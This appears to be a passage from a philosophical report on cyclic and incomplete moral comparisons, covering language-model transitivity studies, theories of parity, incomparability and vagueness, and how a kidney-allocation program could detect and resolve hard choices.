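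The researchers counted contradictions, such as answers implying both that one outcome was better than another and that it was no better. They included contradictions that appeared only through a chain of choices. Between 71% and 78% of participants made none, depending on the version of the story. Simulated participants who answered at random made a median of 61. Some participants could not contradict themselves because they always spared every civilian or every soldier. But among those who chose a compromise at least once, 59% made no contradictions in the version where everyone was unwilling, and 92% made seven or fewer.

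Both studies suggest that cycles are uncommon in ordinary moral choices. Neither tests the spectrum argument, which requires a long chain of options that differ slightly in intensity and greatly in duration. In the war problem, people also weigh lives against lives, which probably makes it easier to be consistent than when they weigh years of waiting against dependants.

### Evidence from language models

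Wasson and colleagues gave five language models pairs of one-sentence scenarios and asked which was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. In one, a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike, and in another, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats. Seven principles make 21 pairs. They used six sets of scenarios, from more to less serious, and presented each pair in both orders, so every model had 12 sets of 21 choices. They could read the probability that each model gave to answering "1" or "2", so they did not need to repeat the questions.

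Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking, eight of them firmly. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking, six of them firmly. DeepSeek V3.2 had nine sets that fitted a single ranking, none firmly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* explains circular answers as a mixture of transitive orders, but only 13 of the 60 sets in this experiment fitted such a mixture.

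Reversing the order of the two scenarios, which should not matter, changed the ranking or the location of the cycles in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and as the second-least serious in the reversed order. The count also includes smaller changes, such as a swap of two neighbouring principles. Reversal changed whether the answers fitted a single ranking in only eight of the 30 cases.

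Averaging hid most of this. When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking and mixture tests. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, much as most people in Regenwetter and colleagues' study did. But the averaged rankings did not match those from any individual set. Averaging can create order that neither set of answers has. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and reverses all these preferences when the scenarios appear in the other order. Neither set of answers fits a mixture, but their average, 50% on every pair, does.

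Averaging can also create a cycle. Suppose a model's probabilities for A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The first set gives the order A, B, C and the second gives B, C, A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The results from the 28 people and the 60 sets don't justify concluding that people are consistent and language models are not. The researchers had to estimate people's probabilities from a limited number of answers, so the statistical tests allow for error in those estimates. They read the models' probabilities directly and allowed for almost no error. Wasson and colleagues also cite the human study as one that pools answers across different items, and most of the models passed too after pooling.

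The researchers also turned off reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer, because their method could not extract probabilities after it. Models that reason first sometimes reach different conclusions, and nobody has yet shown whether their moral choices are more transitive. The researchers questioned the models between January and April 2026, and developers have since released newer versions.

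*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gives some reason to expect newer models to have fewer cycles. Among 20 models, the more capable ones had fewer, while those that strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position had more. Among models without a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.60 for choices involving items from Quora, a question-and-answer website. For choices involving GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, it was −0.25, which could easily be chance.

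Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested another 20 models in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* and found that many substantially violated transitivity. They used gambles that earlier studies had chosen because they produce cycles in people's choices, and several of the models were small or old. The results show that cycles also occur outside moral questions, but they don't show how often cycles would occur in a hospital's cases.

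### What to do with a cycle

Designers can treat a cycle as noise and apply Kemeny's rule, choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. Suppose a doctor answers each question 20 times over several weeks, choosing A over B 18 times, B over C 16 times, and C over A 11 times. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 2 + 4 + 11 = 17 of the 60 answers. The next best ranking is C, A, B, which contradicts 27. Because the doctor's answers on C and A are nearly even, it is reasonable to give up the preference for C over A.

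Choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers works much less well if the doctor answered each question only once. Three rankings then tie, with one contradicted answer each, so the data give no reason to prefer any of them. A program that chose one anyway would have no moral reason for giving the kidney to one patient over another. The doctor may also have been unable to decide on one of the questions. *Extracting preference relations from data* notes that forced choices always produce a preference between the options, so the data would not show this indecision.

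Asking again is slower but can reveal why the cycle arose. The hospital could show the doctor all three answers together and ask which one they would withdraw. A doctor who forgot about dependants in one comparison can then correct that answer, which is better than resolving the cycle by formula. For a language model, designers can reverse the order of the patients and let the model reason before it answers. They should check that both orders give the same result before averaging them, since the average may suggest a ranking that neither order supports. Asking again is less useful when someone finds every step of the spectrum convincing, because they already know that their answers conflict, and pressing them for consistency may only produce an arbitrary change.

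The case for keeping a cycle is strongest when the answers are firm, stable and supported by reasons. If a doctor makes each choice in the cycle 95% of the time, the sum in the mixture test is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.05 = 1.85, far above the limit of 1. Neither noise around a single ranking nor a change between rankings explains such answers. The program then needs a way to store them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that gives each option a list of numbers instead of a single score. In a simple version, patients A, B and C have the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To compare two patients, the program multiplies the first number of one by the second number of the other, does the same the other way round, and subtracts:

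s(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

The result is about 0.87 for A against B, for B against C and for C against A. The Bradley–Terry curve converts each to a probability of 70%, so the model reproduces the cycle, whereas single scores would have produced a three-way tie.

After storing the cycle, the program still has to decide who gets the kidney, which requires a rule that considers the whole set of options. Gustafsson discusses the *Uncovered-Choice Rule*, which rejects an option if another available option beats both that option and everything that option beats. In the three-patient cycle, the rule permits all three choices. For example, it permits B even though A beats B, because B beats C and A does not. It would, however, reject giving A the kidney after six hours of pointless delay, because giving it to A immediately is better and beats everything that the delayed option beats.

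The program must apply the rule to every outcome it could still bring about and then keep to the result. Suppose it plans to give the kidney to B, which the rule permits, and moves the organ from A to C and then to B. If it applies the rule again when the only choice left is between B and a delayed transplant for A, it may choose the delayed transplant, which it rejected at the start.

A judge could also look at all ten patients in pain at once and ask whose suffering would be worst. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that there are several ways to pick the best option from a spectrum, and that none of them depends on whether "better than" is transitive. A judge might choose patient 7, whom the cubed score also ranks worst, because five years at level 4 combine serious pain with a long duration. This would conflict with the judge's earlier view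 that patient 8's suffering is worse than patient 7's. Someone who accepts Temkin's explanation can say that different factors matter when all ten patients are present. But then the choice between patients 7 and 8 may change when the others leave the list. A hospital that thinks a patient's claim should not depend on who else is waiting therefore has a reason to resolve the cycle instead.

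## When neither option is better and they are not equal

A judge whose comparisons contain no cycles may still leave some pairs unranked. A doctor may know every relevant fact about patients A and B, think hard, and conclude that neither has the stronger claim to a kidney. Many such pairs are not ties, though it is natural to record them that way.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose new test results show that A would gain 13 years of life from the transplant, not 12. Call the patient with this better outlook A+. The doctor agrees that A+ has a stronger claim than A had, but still does not think that A+ has a stronger claim than B. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) sets out what follows:

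1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore, A and B are not equally good.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. But A+ is better than A and not better than B. So A is not better than B, worse than B, or equally good.

Chang traces the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa in 1974 and notes that the statistician Leonard Savage used a related test in 1954 to distinguish preference from indifference. A hospital could also use the test when a doctor is torn between two patients. The original pair was probably a tie if one more month of life for either patient decides the choice, but probably not if a whole year makes no difference.

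According to the first and third premises, neither patient *is* better, which is a stronger claim than that the doctor cannot tell which one is. Philosophers who explain these cases differently disagree mainly about whether to accept these two premises.

### A range of weights

Amartya Sen's intersection approach represents such cases precisely. *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome, 1997) describes how Sen considers a society that must weigh some people's good against other people's but can do so only roughly. Each set of weights within a reasonable range produces a complete ranking of the options. One option is clearly above another if it ranks higher in all of these rankings.

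For the kidney program, we again score each criterion from 0 for the worst of the three patients to 1 for the best. Suppose the ethics committee sets the weight of dependants at 0.2 but agrees only that the weight of life-years should be between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to waiting. We score A+ on the same scale, so a gain of 13 years scores 1.167.

| Weight of life-years | Weight of waiting | A | A+ | B | C |
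|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.567 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A and B both beat C at every permitted weight. A beats B only if the weight of life-years is above about 0.467, so the rankings disagree on A and B. A+ beats A at every weight, but B still beats A+ by 0.60 to 0.567 when the weight is 0.4. The three premises of the small-improvement argument therefore hold if "better" means "ahead at every permitted weight". No single weight could produce the same pattern, because the only weight that ties A with B is 0.467, and A+ beats B at that weight.

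The program only has to check the weights 0.4 and 0.6. The gap between two patients' scores changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so a patient who leads at both ends of the range also leads in between. The resulting ranking is transitive, because if one patient leads a second at every weight in the range, and the second leads a third at every weight, then the first also leads the third. This range settles two of the three pairs, while dominance, the ranking that results if the committee allows every set of positive weights, settles none.

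The committee can be less exact about the weights under this approach, but it must still decide which weights are reasonable, and that is a moral judgement. If it had set the lower limit of the range at 0.47, A would have beaten B outright.

### Why a range of scores for each patient is not enough

Simplifying the model to store only each patient's lowest and highest scores can prevent it from ranking A+ above A, even though A+ is the same patient with an extra year of life. A ranges from 0.50 to 0.70, A+ from 0.567 to 0.80, and B from 0.50 to 0.60. Under one possible rule, a patient is better only if their lowest score exceeds the other's highest. This rule does not place A+ above A, because their ranges overlap.

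A weaker rule requires only that both ends of one range be higher than the corresponding ends of the other. It correctly places A+ above A, but it also places A+ above B, although B scores higher at a weight of 0.4. The ranges do not show which scores occur at the same weight. When B scores 0.60, A+ scores 0.567, not 0.80.

Rabinowicz's *Value Relations* (2008) proves that the problem with the stricter rule is general. He imagines trips to Australia and South Africa, each with or without a $100 bonus. Each trip is better with the bonus, but adding the bonus to one does not make it better than the other without it. Suppose each option has a range, and without the bonus, the top of Australia's range is at least as high as the top of South Africa's. Under the stricter rule, the range for Australia with the bonus must lie wholly above the range for Australia without it. It therefore also lies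 wholly above South Africa's range, which contradicts the example. If the top of South Africa's range is higher, the same reasoning applies with the trips swapped. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* also proves that ranges of this kind cannot represent parity.

Ranges do work if the program stores one for each pair of patients. A's lead over B runs from −0.10 to 0.20, so neither is better. A+'s lead over A is always positive, running from 0.067 to 0.10, so A+ is better.

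### Ignorance of the true ranking

The simplest explanation of the doctor's difficulty is that life-years have one correct weight, which the doctor does not know. One patient then has the stronger claim, unless that weight makes their claims equal. This view keeps the three standard relations (better, worse and equal), and people with limited time and knowledge plausibly do misjudge complicated trade-offs. On this view, the small-improvement argument fails because the doctor is entitled to conclude only that they cannot tell which option is better, not that neither is.

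Chang answers with examples in which the chooser can hardly be ignorant of the relevant facts. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier than it was, but still not tastier than the sorbet. It is hard to see what else the person could learn about their own taste that would settle which is tastier. Chang thinks the same can be true of important choices, such as choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

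A doctor has no such authority over who ought to get a kidney. Chang argues that in such cases people need only practical certainty, meaning enough confidence for what is at stake. Someone can be sure enough that they turned off the kitchen light to keep driving to work, but would need to be much surer that they hadn't left a baby in the car. She accepts that practical certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are high, so her reply is least convincing for choices like the hospital's.

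The ignorance view has a different problem with moral weights. In the model, a patient who matches A on waiting and dependants clearly loses to B if they would gain fewer than 10 life-years, and clearly wins if they would gain more than 13.5. If there is one correct weight, priority switches from B to the other patient at an exact point between these limits, perhaps at 11 years and 4 months, and nobody knows how to find it. Broome finds such undetectable boundaries unbelievable, both for colours and for values. They will be less troubling to someone who thinks that moral facts can be undiscoverable.

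### Incomparability

The philosopher Joseph Raz accepts the small-improvement argument and concludes that the two options are incomparable. As Constantinescu (2011) puts this view in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, it is false that the first option is better, false that it is worse, and false that the two are equally good. Raz applies the view to careers, such as those of a clarinettist and a lawyer. Raz and Broome often call such options "incommensurable", a word used in this report for values without a common unit.

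Some pairs of options can be incomparable while others are comparable. Patients A and B may be incomparable even though both are better choices than C, and even though a patient who is otherwise like A but would gain 14 years is a better choice than B.

One objection is that the conclusion assumes one thing can only be better than, worse than or equal to another. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang describes two people comparing the fish they have caught. One believes that comparable things must be better or worse than each other. The other says that their fish are equally good, and points out that a fish and its exact duplicate are surely comparable. The first person has overlooked equality, and people who recognize only three relations might be overlooking a fourth. The story shows that a fourth relation is conceivable, but not that one exists.

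Chang's main objection is that incomparability makes rational choice hard to explain. Raz says that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make choosing it rational. Chang replies that if the want is relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison, and the pear would have been better. If it was not relevant, bringing it in changes the question. In her view, people can only "plump" for one of two incomparable options, selecting it without the guidance of reason.

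A defender of Raz can answer that a choice is rational if no available option is better. Chang thinks this confuses an option that was compared and found not to be worse with one that is "not worse" only because no comparison was possible. The distinction is real, but it weakens this defense less in the kidney case than in her examples, because the doctor has compared both patients with C. The doctor therefore has good reason to choose one of the two, even without a further reason to choose A over B.

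### Parity

In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang proposes a fourth relation beyond "better", "worse" and "equally good". Two options are "on a par" when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She uses the small-improvement argument to rule out the three standard relations and the chaining argument to show that the options are still comparable.

A patient who is like B but would gain only 7 life-years instead of 9 is worse than A at every permitted weight, and therefore comparable with A. Adding one month at a time to this patient's gain leads to B after 24 steps. Chang's principle is that a small improvement in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If that is true at each step, A and B are comparable.

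The chaining argument resembles the *sorites*, an ancient puzzle about heaps of sand that works like the earlier example of hairs and baldness. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument depends in the same improper way on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang had replied that this expression is not vague, but Elson says her defence covers only one of two ways in which vagueness could undermine the argument. The argument may fail even if the expression is precise, because one small step can cross an exact limit of comparability. Someone who thinks that A and B are incomparable will say that one of the 24 steps does.

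Chang restricts her principle to cases where people balance considerations informally, because a fixed rule can have sudden breaks. The range of weights is such a rule. Once the patient's gain passes 7.5 years, A is no longer better in every permitted ranking. The model does not determine whether the options are then incomparable or on a par.

Chang also describes parity directly, in terms of the size and direction of the difference between two options. If the options are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is greater than zero but favours neither. For example, Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in very different ways, but this difference does not make either of them more creative overall. Such a difference may seem mysterious to readers used to measuring lengths, because two lengths cannot differ without one being longer. Chang answers that values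 have qualities as well as quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to behave like lengths.

#### Why parity is not transitive

The same patients also show that parity is not transitive, since A is on a par with B, and B is on a par with A+, but A+ is better than A. Because equality is transitive, a program that records parity as a tie would have to treat A and A+ as equal, and so give the extra year of life no value.

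This is consistent with "better than" being transitive. In the model, A+ is better than A, and B is unranked against both, so there is no cycle. Two options can be on a par even if they are some distance apart, and several such distances can add up to a clear advantage.

### Vagueness

Broome thinks it is usually vague which option is better in such cases. He asks whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive, and answers that it is indeterminate how size, technical achievement and importance in the landscape weigh against one another. He distinguishes *hard* indeterminacy, where it is false that either is more impressive, from *soft* indeterminacy, where this is neither true nor false.

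Broome's argument that "better than" is soft uses his *collapsing principle*. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He illustrates it with Canberra's practice of naming suburbs after great Australians. Suppose two candidates remain, Exe and Wye, and it is false that Wye is the greater but not false that Exe is. The suburb should obviously be named after Exe, and he thinks this could be obvious only if Exe is the greater.

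Suppose that, among the patients who are like A but gain different numbers of life-years, there is a middle zone where it is false that the patient is better than B and false that B is better than the patient. We would expect this zone to have blurred edges. Near the upper edge, it should be false that B is better and vague whether the patient is. But the collapsing principle then implies that the patient is better, so the case is not vague. Hard indeterminacy therefore needs sharp edges. Broome finds sharp edges implausible and concludes that the indeterminacy is soft.

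Broome's own view still implies that there is an exact point at which "this patient is better than B" stops being true, even if it does not immediately become false. He calls this implication paradoxical and accepts it as the lesser evil.

Critics have mainly attacked the principle. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that it leads to a contradiction if there are any borderline cases and has nothing to apply to if there are none. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, denies the contradiction but still finds the principle implausible. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version to avoid the most common type of counterexample. The suburb example is also open to question. Wye is definitely not greater, so giving the prize to Exe is the safe choice, and that could be reason enough to do it even if Exe is not definitely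 greater.

The vagueness view can be defended without the principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that the view explains most of the puzzling features of these cases, though he admits that it has not been popular. The two kinds of indeterminacy may also occur together. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, adds vagueness to a model that already allows for options that are definitely not better, worse or equal.

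*Supervaluation*, the theory of vagueness that Broome discusses in most detail, fits the range of weights closely. Each permitted weight is one way of making "better" precise, and a statement is true if it holds at every permitted weight. "A is better than B" is then neither true nor false. But "either A is better, or B is better, or they are equally good" is true, because one of the three holds at every weight. Broome suggests that one statement is truer than another if it holds wherever the other does and in some further cases. "A+ is better than B" is therefore truer than "A is better than B", because it holds for every weight above 0.42, while "A is better than B" holds only for weights above 0.467.

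Chang objects that vagueness would make hard choices too easy. If it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald, we can settle the question arbitrarily and nothing is left to resolve. But after an arbitrary decision between two careers, something still seems unresolved. She calls this the "problem of resolutional remainder". That feeling could be regret at losing the good features of the other career, which people can have after any difficult choice, so it is weak evidence against vagueness.

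### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz defines comparisons in terms of the preferences that reason requires or permits. He builds on a proposal by Joshua Gert and on an older tradition of understanding value through the attitudes that fit it. His definitions apply to judges who are familiar with both options.

| Relation | What reason allows |
|---|---|
| A is better than B | The judge must prefer A |
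| A and B are equally good | The judge must be indifferent |
| A and B are on a par | The judge may prefer A and may prefer B |
| A and B are incomparable | The judge may not prefer either or be indifferent |

A judge who is indifferent between two options has weighed the reasons, found them balanced, and would readily accept either option. A judge can also lack a preference without being indifferent. That judge may still choose, but without resolving the conflict between the reasons.

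A person can have four possible attitudes to a pair of options: preferring A, preferring B, being indifferent, or having no attitude. At least one must be permissible, and each combination of permissible attitudes is a different relation, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Some of them may never occur. Rabinowicz doubts, for example, that options of the same general kind are ever strictly incomparable. His best candidate is a tragic dilemma in which a parent must choose which child to save, but he suspects that morality, not rationality, rules out a preference there.

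Some of the 15 relations do not fit the usual vocabulary. Suppose a patient is like A but would gain exactly 13.5 years. This patient ties with B at a weight of 0.4 and leads at every higher weight. If each weight represents a permissible ranking, a judge may prefer this patient or be indifferent, but may not prefer B. Rabinowicz says this patient is then at least as good as B, but neither better nor equally good, which standard definitions do not allow.

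His account makes parity less mysterious, since two well-informed people can clearly have different preferences without either being irrational. But it is hard to say what a preference is. If preferring A to B means judging that A is better, then anyone who prefers A when the two are on a par has made a mistake, and it is odd to call a mistake permissible. Rabinowicz avoids this by treating a preference as a disposition to choose for reasons. He later conceded that his approach faced several objections, and *Value relations revisited* (2012) reinterprets preference to meet them. He also admits that his model makes "better than" transitive only because it requires every permissible preference ranking to be transitive, and many people are more certain that "better than" is transitive than that permissible preferences must be.

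### What the range of weights can represent

All five accounts can use the same table of scores, but they interpret the weights differently.

| Account | What a permitted weight is | What it means if the weights disagree about A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | A candidate for the one correct weight | One is better or they are equal, but we don't know which |
| Incomparability | One reasonable evaluation | No comparative relation holds |
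| Parity | One legitimate way to understand the covering value | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal |
| Vagueness | One way to make "better" precise | It is neither true nor false that A is better |
| Permissible preferences | A ranking that a judge may have | A judge may prefer either |

The model therefore shows which comparisons are settled, but not why the others are unsettled. It cannot distinguish parity from incomparability, because every weight ranks every pair. Rabinowicz solves this by allowing permissible rankings to leave some pairs unranked. A and B are then on a par if some rankings favour A and others favour B, and incomparable if every ranking leaves them unranked. The ignorance view needs a different addition, a probability for each weight. The vagueness view would have to explain the exact limits of 0.4 and 0.6 or make them imprecise, since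 the committee probably cannot say why 0.39 is unreasonable.

### Which differences would change a decision

Everyone who accepts the committee's range can agree that C should not receive the kidney. The accounts differ about A and B, and the ignorance view differs most from the others. On that view there is a correct weight, so the hospital has a reason to look for it and can act on probabilities in the meantime. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely to be correct, A has a two-thirds chance of being better than B and an average score of 0.60 to B's 0.55, so A should probably get the kidney. An extra year of life for A raises the chance to 90%. On the other accounts, there is no unknown correct weight for these probabilities to describe, and A is not better just because A scores higher at more of the permitted weights.

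The accounts also differ on how to handle doctors' conflicting answers. If doctors are trying to find one correct weight, averaging their estimates may cancel some of their errors. If they have different permissible preferences, there may be no errors to cancel, and an average weight of 0.5 would hide that choosing B is also rationally permissible. If "better" is vague, the hospital could adopt 0.5 as an official convention without claiming to have discovered the correct weight. It would still need to justify that number, because 0.45 would give the kidney to B.

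Whether A and B are on a par or incomparable matters less to a program with one kidney to give, since neither account identifies a better choice. Chang argues that the distinction still matters in practice, because a person can choose rationally between options that are on a par but not between incomparable ones. For a hospital, the difference would mainly affect what it could tell the patient who was not chosen. If the two patients' claims were on a par, it could say that it had compared them and found that neither was stronger. If they were incomparable, it could say only that both were stronger than C's.

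## What a machine can do when no option is best

The ethics committee's range of weights rules out patient C and leaves the kidney program with A and B, neither of whom is the better choice. The program can pick one at random, apply a fixed tie-break, give a person both names with the reasons for choosing each, or stop and refer the decision. Whichever response the hospital prefers, the program must first be able to detect that no remaining option is best.

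### Noticing a hard choice

The philosopher Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents built to optimise several objectives cannot notice when no option is best. Wang calls such choices hard and the options "incommensurable".

Such agents usually combine their objectives into a single number. A self-driving car's planner, for example, adds up weighted costs for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by testing them in scenarios, and nobody claims they express a considered view about how to distribute risk. If the kidney program gives life-years a weight of 0.5, A wins by 0.60 to 0.55, and the output looks the same as it would in an easy case.

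Other agents use Pareto optimisation, which lists every option that no other option dominates. For the hospital, that list is A, B and C, so it doesn't even rule out C. If one patient would gain thirty years and another would gain one year but had waited a day longer, the list would include both, although few doctors would find that choice hard. Measures of an agent's uncertainty don't identify hard choices either. An agent that gives A and B a 50% chance each may lack data, rate them as equal, or have found a hard choice.

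Wang's solution is an *ensemble*, a set of reward models inside one agent, each with slightly different weights. The agent prefers an option only if every model ranks it higher. If the ensemble has one model at each end of the committee's range of weights, the first ranks B higher and the second ranks A higher, so the agent flags the choice as hard. The models still rank the options differently after a small improvement to A.

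Wang does not test the idea, and much depends on where the weights come from. If developers train several models on the same forced answers, disagreement between the models may only mean that the data are sparse. Wang stresses the difference between uncertainty about one correct set of weights and a range of equally permissible sets. Ensembles representing the two could look identical to an observer, but only uncertainty calls for more data.

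Benavoli and colleagues show that a program can learn such preferences if people may decline to choose. They simulated a person with two hidden scales of value who kept both options whenever the scales disagreed. From 100 of these choices among 60 options, their program recovered the order of the options on each scale. The options were only points on a line, a much simpler case than a waiting list, but Wang's "cannot" seems to hold only for the usual designs.

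Large language models are a separate case, because a model asked to compare A and B may well output that the choice is hard. Wang considers this a prediction of what a decision maker would write, since the model has no objectives of its own to weigh. A hospital might accept such a prediction if the label was right. Wang doubts that the labels would be reliable, because few data labelers could tell "neither is better" from "equal" or "not sure", and a small group of experts who could would not represent the public.

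### Picking at random or by a fixed rule

A random pick needs only a fair draw and a record of the result. It is quick and gives A and B the same chance. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a robot might treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and flip a coin, but say only that the idea deserves a closer look.

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, objects that flipping a coin in a hard choice is never *intrinsically* permissible, that is, permissible because of how the options relate to each other. She allows coin flips under uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness, but not when options are on a par. There can still be outside reasons to flip a coin, such as lack of time. Wang thinks a coin flip is perfectly acceptable for a small hard choice, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but out of place in a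 grave one. The kidney case is grave, but unlike a choice of career, it involves two people with claims to the same organ, and giving them an equal chance is one way to respect both claims.

Wang raises a different worry, that a random draw breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its actions, and so partly releases the agent from responsibility. This matters only if we want to hold the program itself responsible, because the hospital that chose to use a lottery would still have to answer for it.

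A fixed tie-break is just as quick and gives the same answer every time, but it also sends every close case the same way. If the hospital breaks ties by waiting time, patients like A always lose to patients like B, and waiting time counts for more than the committee agreed.

Applying a tie-break one pair at a time can also cause problems. Suppose the program gives the kidney to the better patient if there is one, and otherwise to whoever has waited longer. The scores below use the same scale as before, which allows values below 0 and above 1.

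| Patient | Life-years gained | Years waited | Dependants | Score at weight 0.4 | Score at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| H | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| J | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

G is better than H at both weights. H and J are unranked, and H has waited longer, so H beats J. J and G are also unranked, and J has waited longer, so J beats G. The tie-break has created a cycle that was not in the committee's comparisons.

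The program could first find all the maximal patients, here G and J, and apply the tie-break once to that group. J then gets the kidney. But if G leaves the list, H becomes maximal and beats J on waiting time, so H gets the kidney instead. G's presence therefore affects who receives the kidney even though G would not have received it. A safer tie-break is to use a single weight from inside the permitted range. A weight of 0.5 ranks the patients G, J, H regardless of who else is waiting, and this ranking can never contradict a comparison on which every weight in the range agrees.

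### Returning both options or referring the case

If a person was going to make the decision anyway, the program can return both A and B with the reasons for each. It can report that A would gain three more years and has one more dependant, that B has waited four years longer, and that A comes out ahead if the weight of life-years is above 0.467. The person needs time to think, and can decide on grounds that the committee would reject, unless the hospital asks them for their reasons.

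Wang describes a larger, real example in which Bertsimas and colleagues used US records to simulate hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers. Wider sharing gives sicker patients access to organs from other regions but increases transport time. For each policy, the researchers recorded deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distance. They then eliminated the policies that did worse than another on all three measures and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

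The program's designers must also decide what belongs on the shortlist. Patient K would gain ten years, has waited five and has one dependant. K scores 0.57 at a weight of 0.4, behind B, and 0.55 at 0.6, behind A. Neither A nor B is better than K at every weight, so K is maximal, but K does not come first at any permitted weight. Benavoli and colleagues set out two possible rules. One keeps every option that no other option beats at every weight, and the other keeps only options that come first at some weight. The second rule excludes K. That seems right if each weight is a complete view that a reasonable doctor might hold, because no such doctor would choose K. A committee looking for a compromise might still want to see K.

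Referral differs in that the program normally acts alone and stops only for hard choices. It needs a person who can answer in time, and that person's workload depends on how often the program stops. Suppose the three criteria vary independently among patients and follow bell curves with the same spread on the hospital's scale. If the weight for life-years can range from 0.4 to 0.6, about 14% of pairs are unranked. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 leaves 27% unranked. A committee that accepts a wider range of weights as reasonable will therefore have more cases to decide.

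When a hard choice arises in allocating a kidney, a hospital can probably find a doctor to make it before the organ spoils. Wang points out that a car in traffic cannot hand every hard choice to its driver, because this would defeat the purpose of automatic driving and create new dangers. Wang says the same is probably true of automated trading and many medical and military uses. In those settings, the designers have to settle hard choices in advance or let the machine pick.

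### Choosing more than once

Leaving two options unranked is risky if the program can revise its decision. Suppose it assigns a kidney to patient A, who would gain 13 years from surgery today. Before the operation, it reviews the case and switches to patient B, which is permissible because neither patient is the better choice. After another review, it switches back to A, who would now gain only 12 years. Neither switch replaced an option with a worse one, but the final assignment is worse than the first.

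A program with complete and transitive comparisons would not end up worse off this way, because it would switch only to options with at least as high a number as the one it held. The loss also differs from money pumps that exploit cycles, where the agent prefers every trade it makes. Here the program has no objection to the trades and may or may not make them. If it tosses a coin at each review, it ends up with the worse outcome a quarter of the time.

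The program can avoid this loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already passed up. To do this, it keeps a list of the options it has given up. After the switch to B, the list contains treating A with a gain of 13 years. Treating A with a gain of 12 years is worse, so the program stays with B. The program always has a permissible choice as long as it can keep its current option, because that option has already passed the test.

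The rule needs one exception. If B becomes too ill for surgery, A is the only patient left, and a program that followed the rule strictly would waste the kidney. The program should apply the rule only when at least one remaining option satisfies it.

The objection is that choices then depend on history. Two hospitals could have the same policy and the same two patients today, yet one would have to treat B because it once passed up a better outcome for A, while the other could treat either. A's family could fairly ask why a chance that no longer exists should count against A. The hospital can reply that treating B was permissible in any case, and that history here only narrows the program's choice among options already open to it, without ever making it take a worse one. That is a decent answer, but it may not satisfy A's family, since the hospital cannot say that B has the stronger claim.

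*Path independence*, which Benavoli and colleagues treat as a minimal requirement of rationality, shows why the program's history matters. It requires that choosing from a whole list give the same result as choosing from part of it first and then comparing the survivors with the rest. A program that keeps every maximal option meets this condition. Given A with 13 years and B, it keeps both, and when A with 12 years is added, A with 13 years eliminates it. But if the program must select one survivor and chooses B, it discards the option that would have eliminated A with 12 years. A list of passed-up options restores that information.

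Instead of using the list, the hospital could also have the program stay with its first choice unless a new option is better. This gives the same protection if the comparisons are transitive. It is easier to explain, but it favours whichever patient the program names first, so the hospital would want to make that first selection fairly.

### Chang's Parity Framework

Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and people to resolve them. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a talk in which Chang described two fundamental mistakes about human values in the design of AI. One is the assumption that an option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, which her theory of parity rejects. She also described this mistake to an Oxford student newspaper, in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026). According to the abstract of another talk, ANU's *artificial intelligence and value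 alignment*, machines can therefore select A, select B or choose arbitrarily, but have no way to report a hard choice.

Chang gives the fullest account of her alternative, the Parity Framework, in a workshop draft in *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025). She identifies the other mistake as using measurable proxies for values. Amazon once built a recruitment program that looked for applicants who resembled past successful employees. Most of those employees were men, and the program marked down applications that mentioned women's clubs. Another program used predicted medical costs to find the sickest patients. It missed more than half of the Black patients it should have found, because they tended to receive less care for the same illness.

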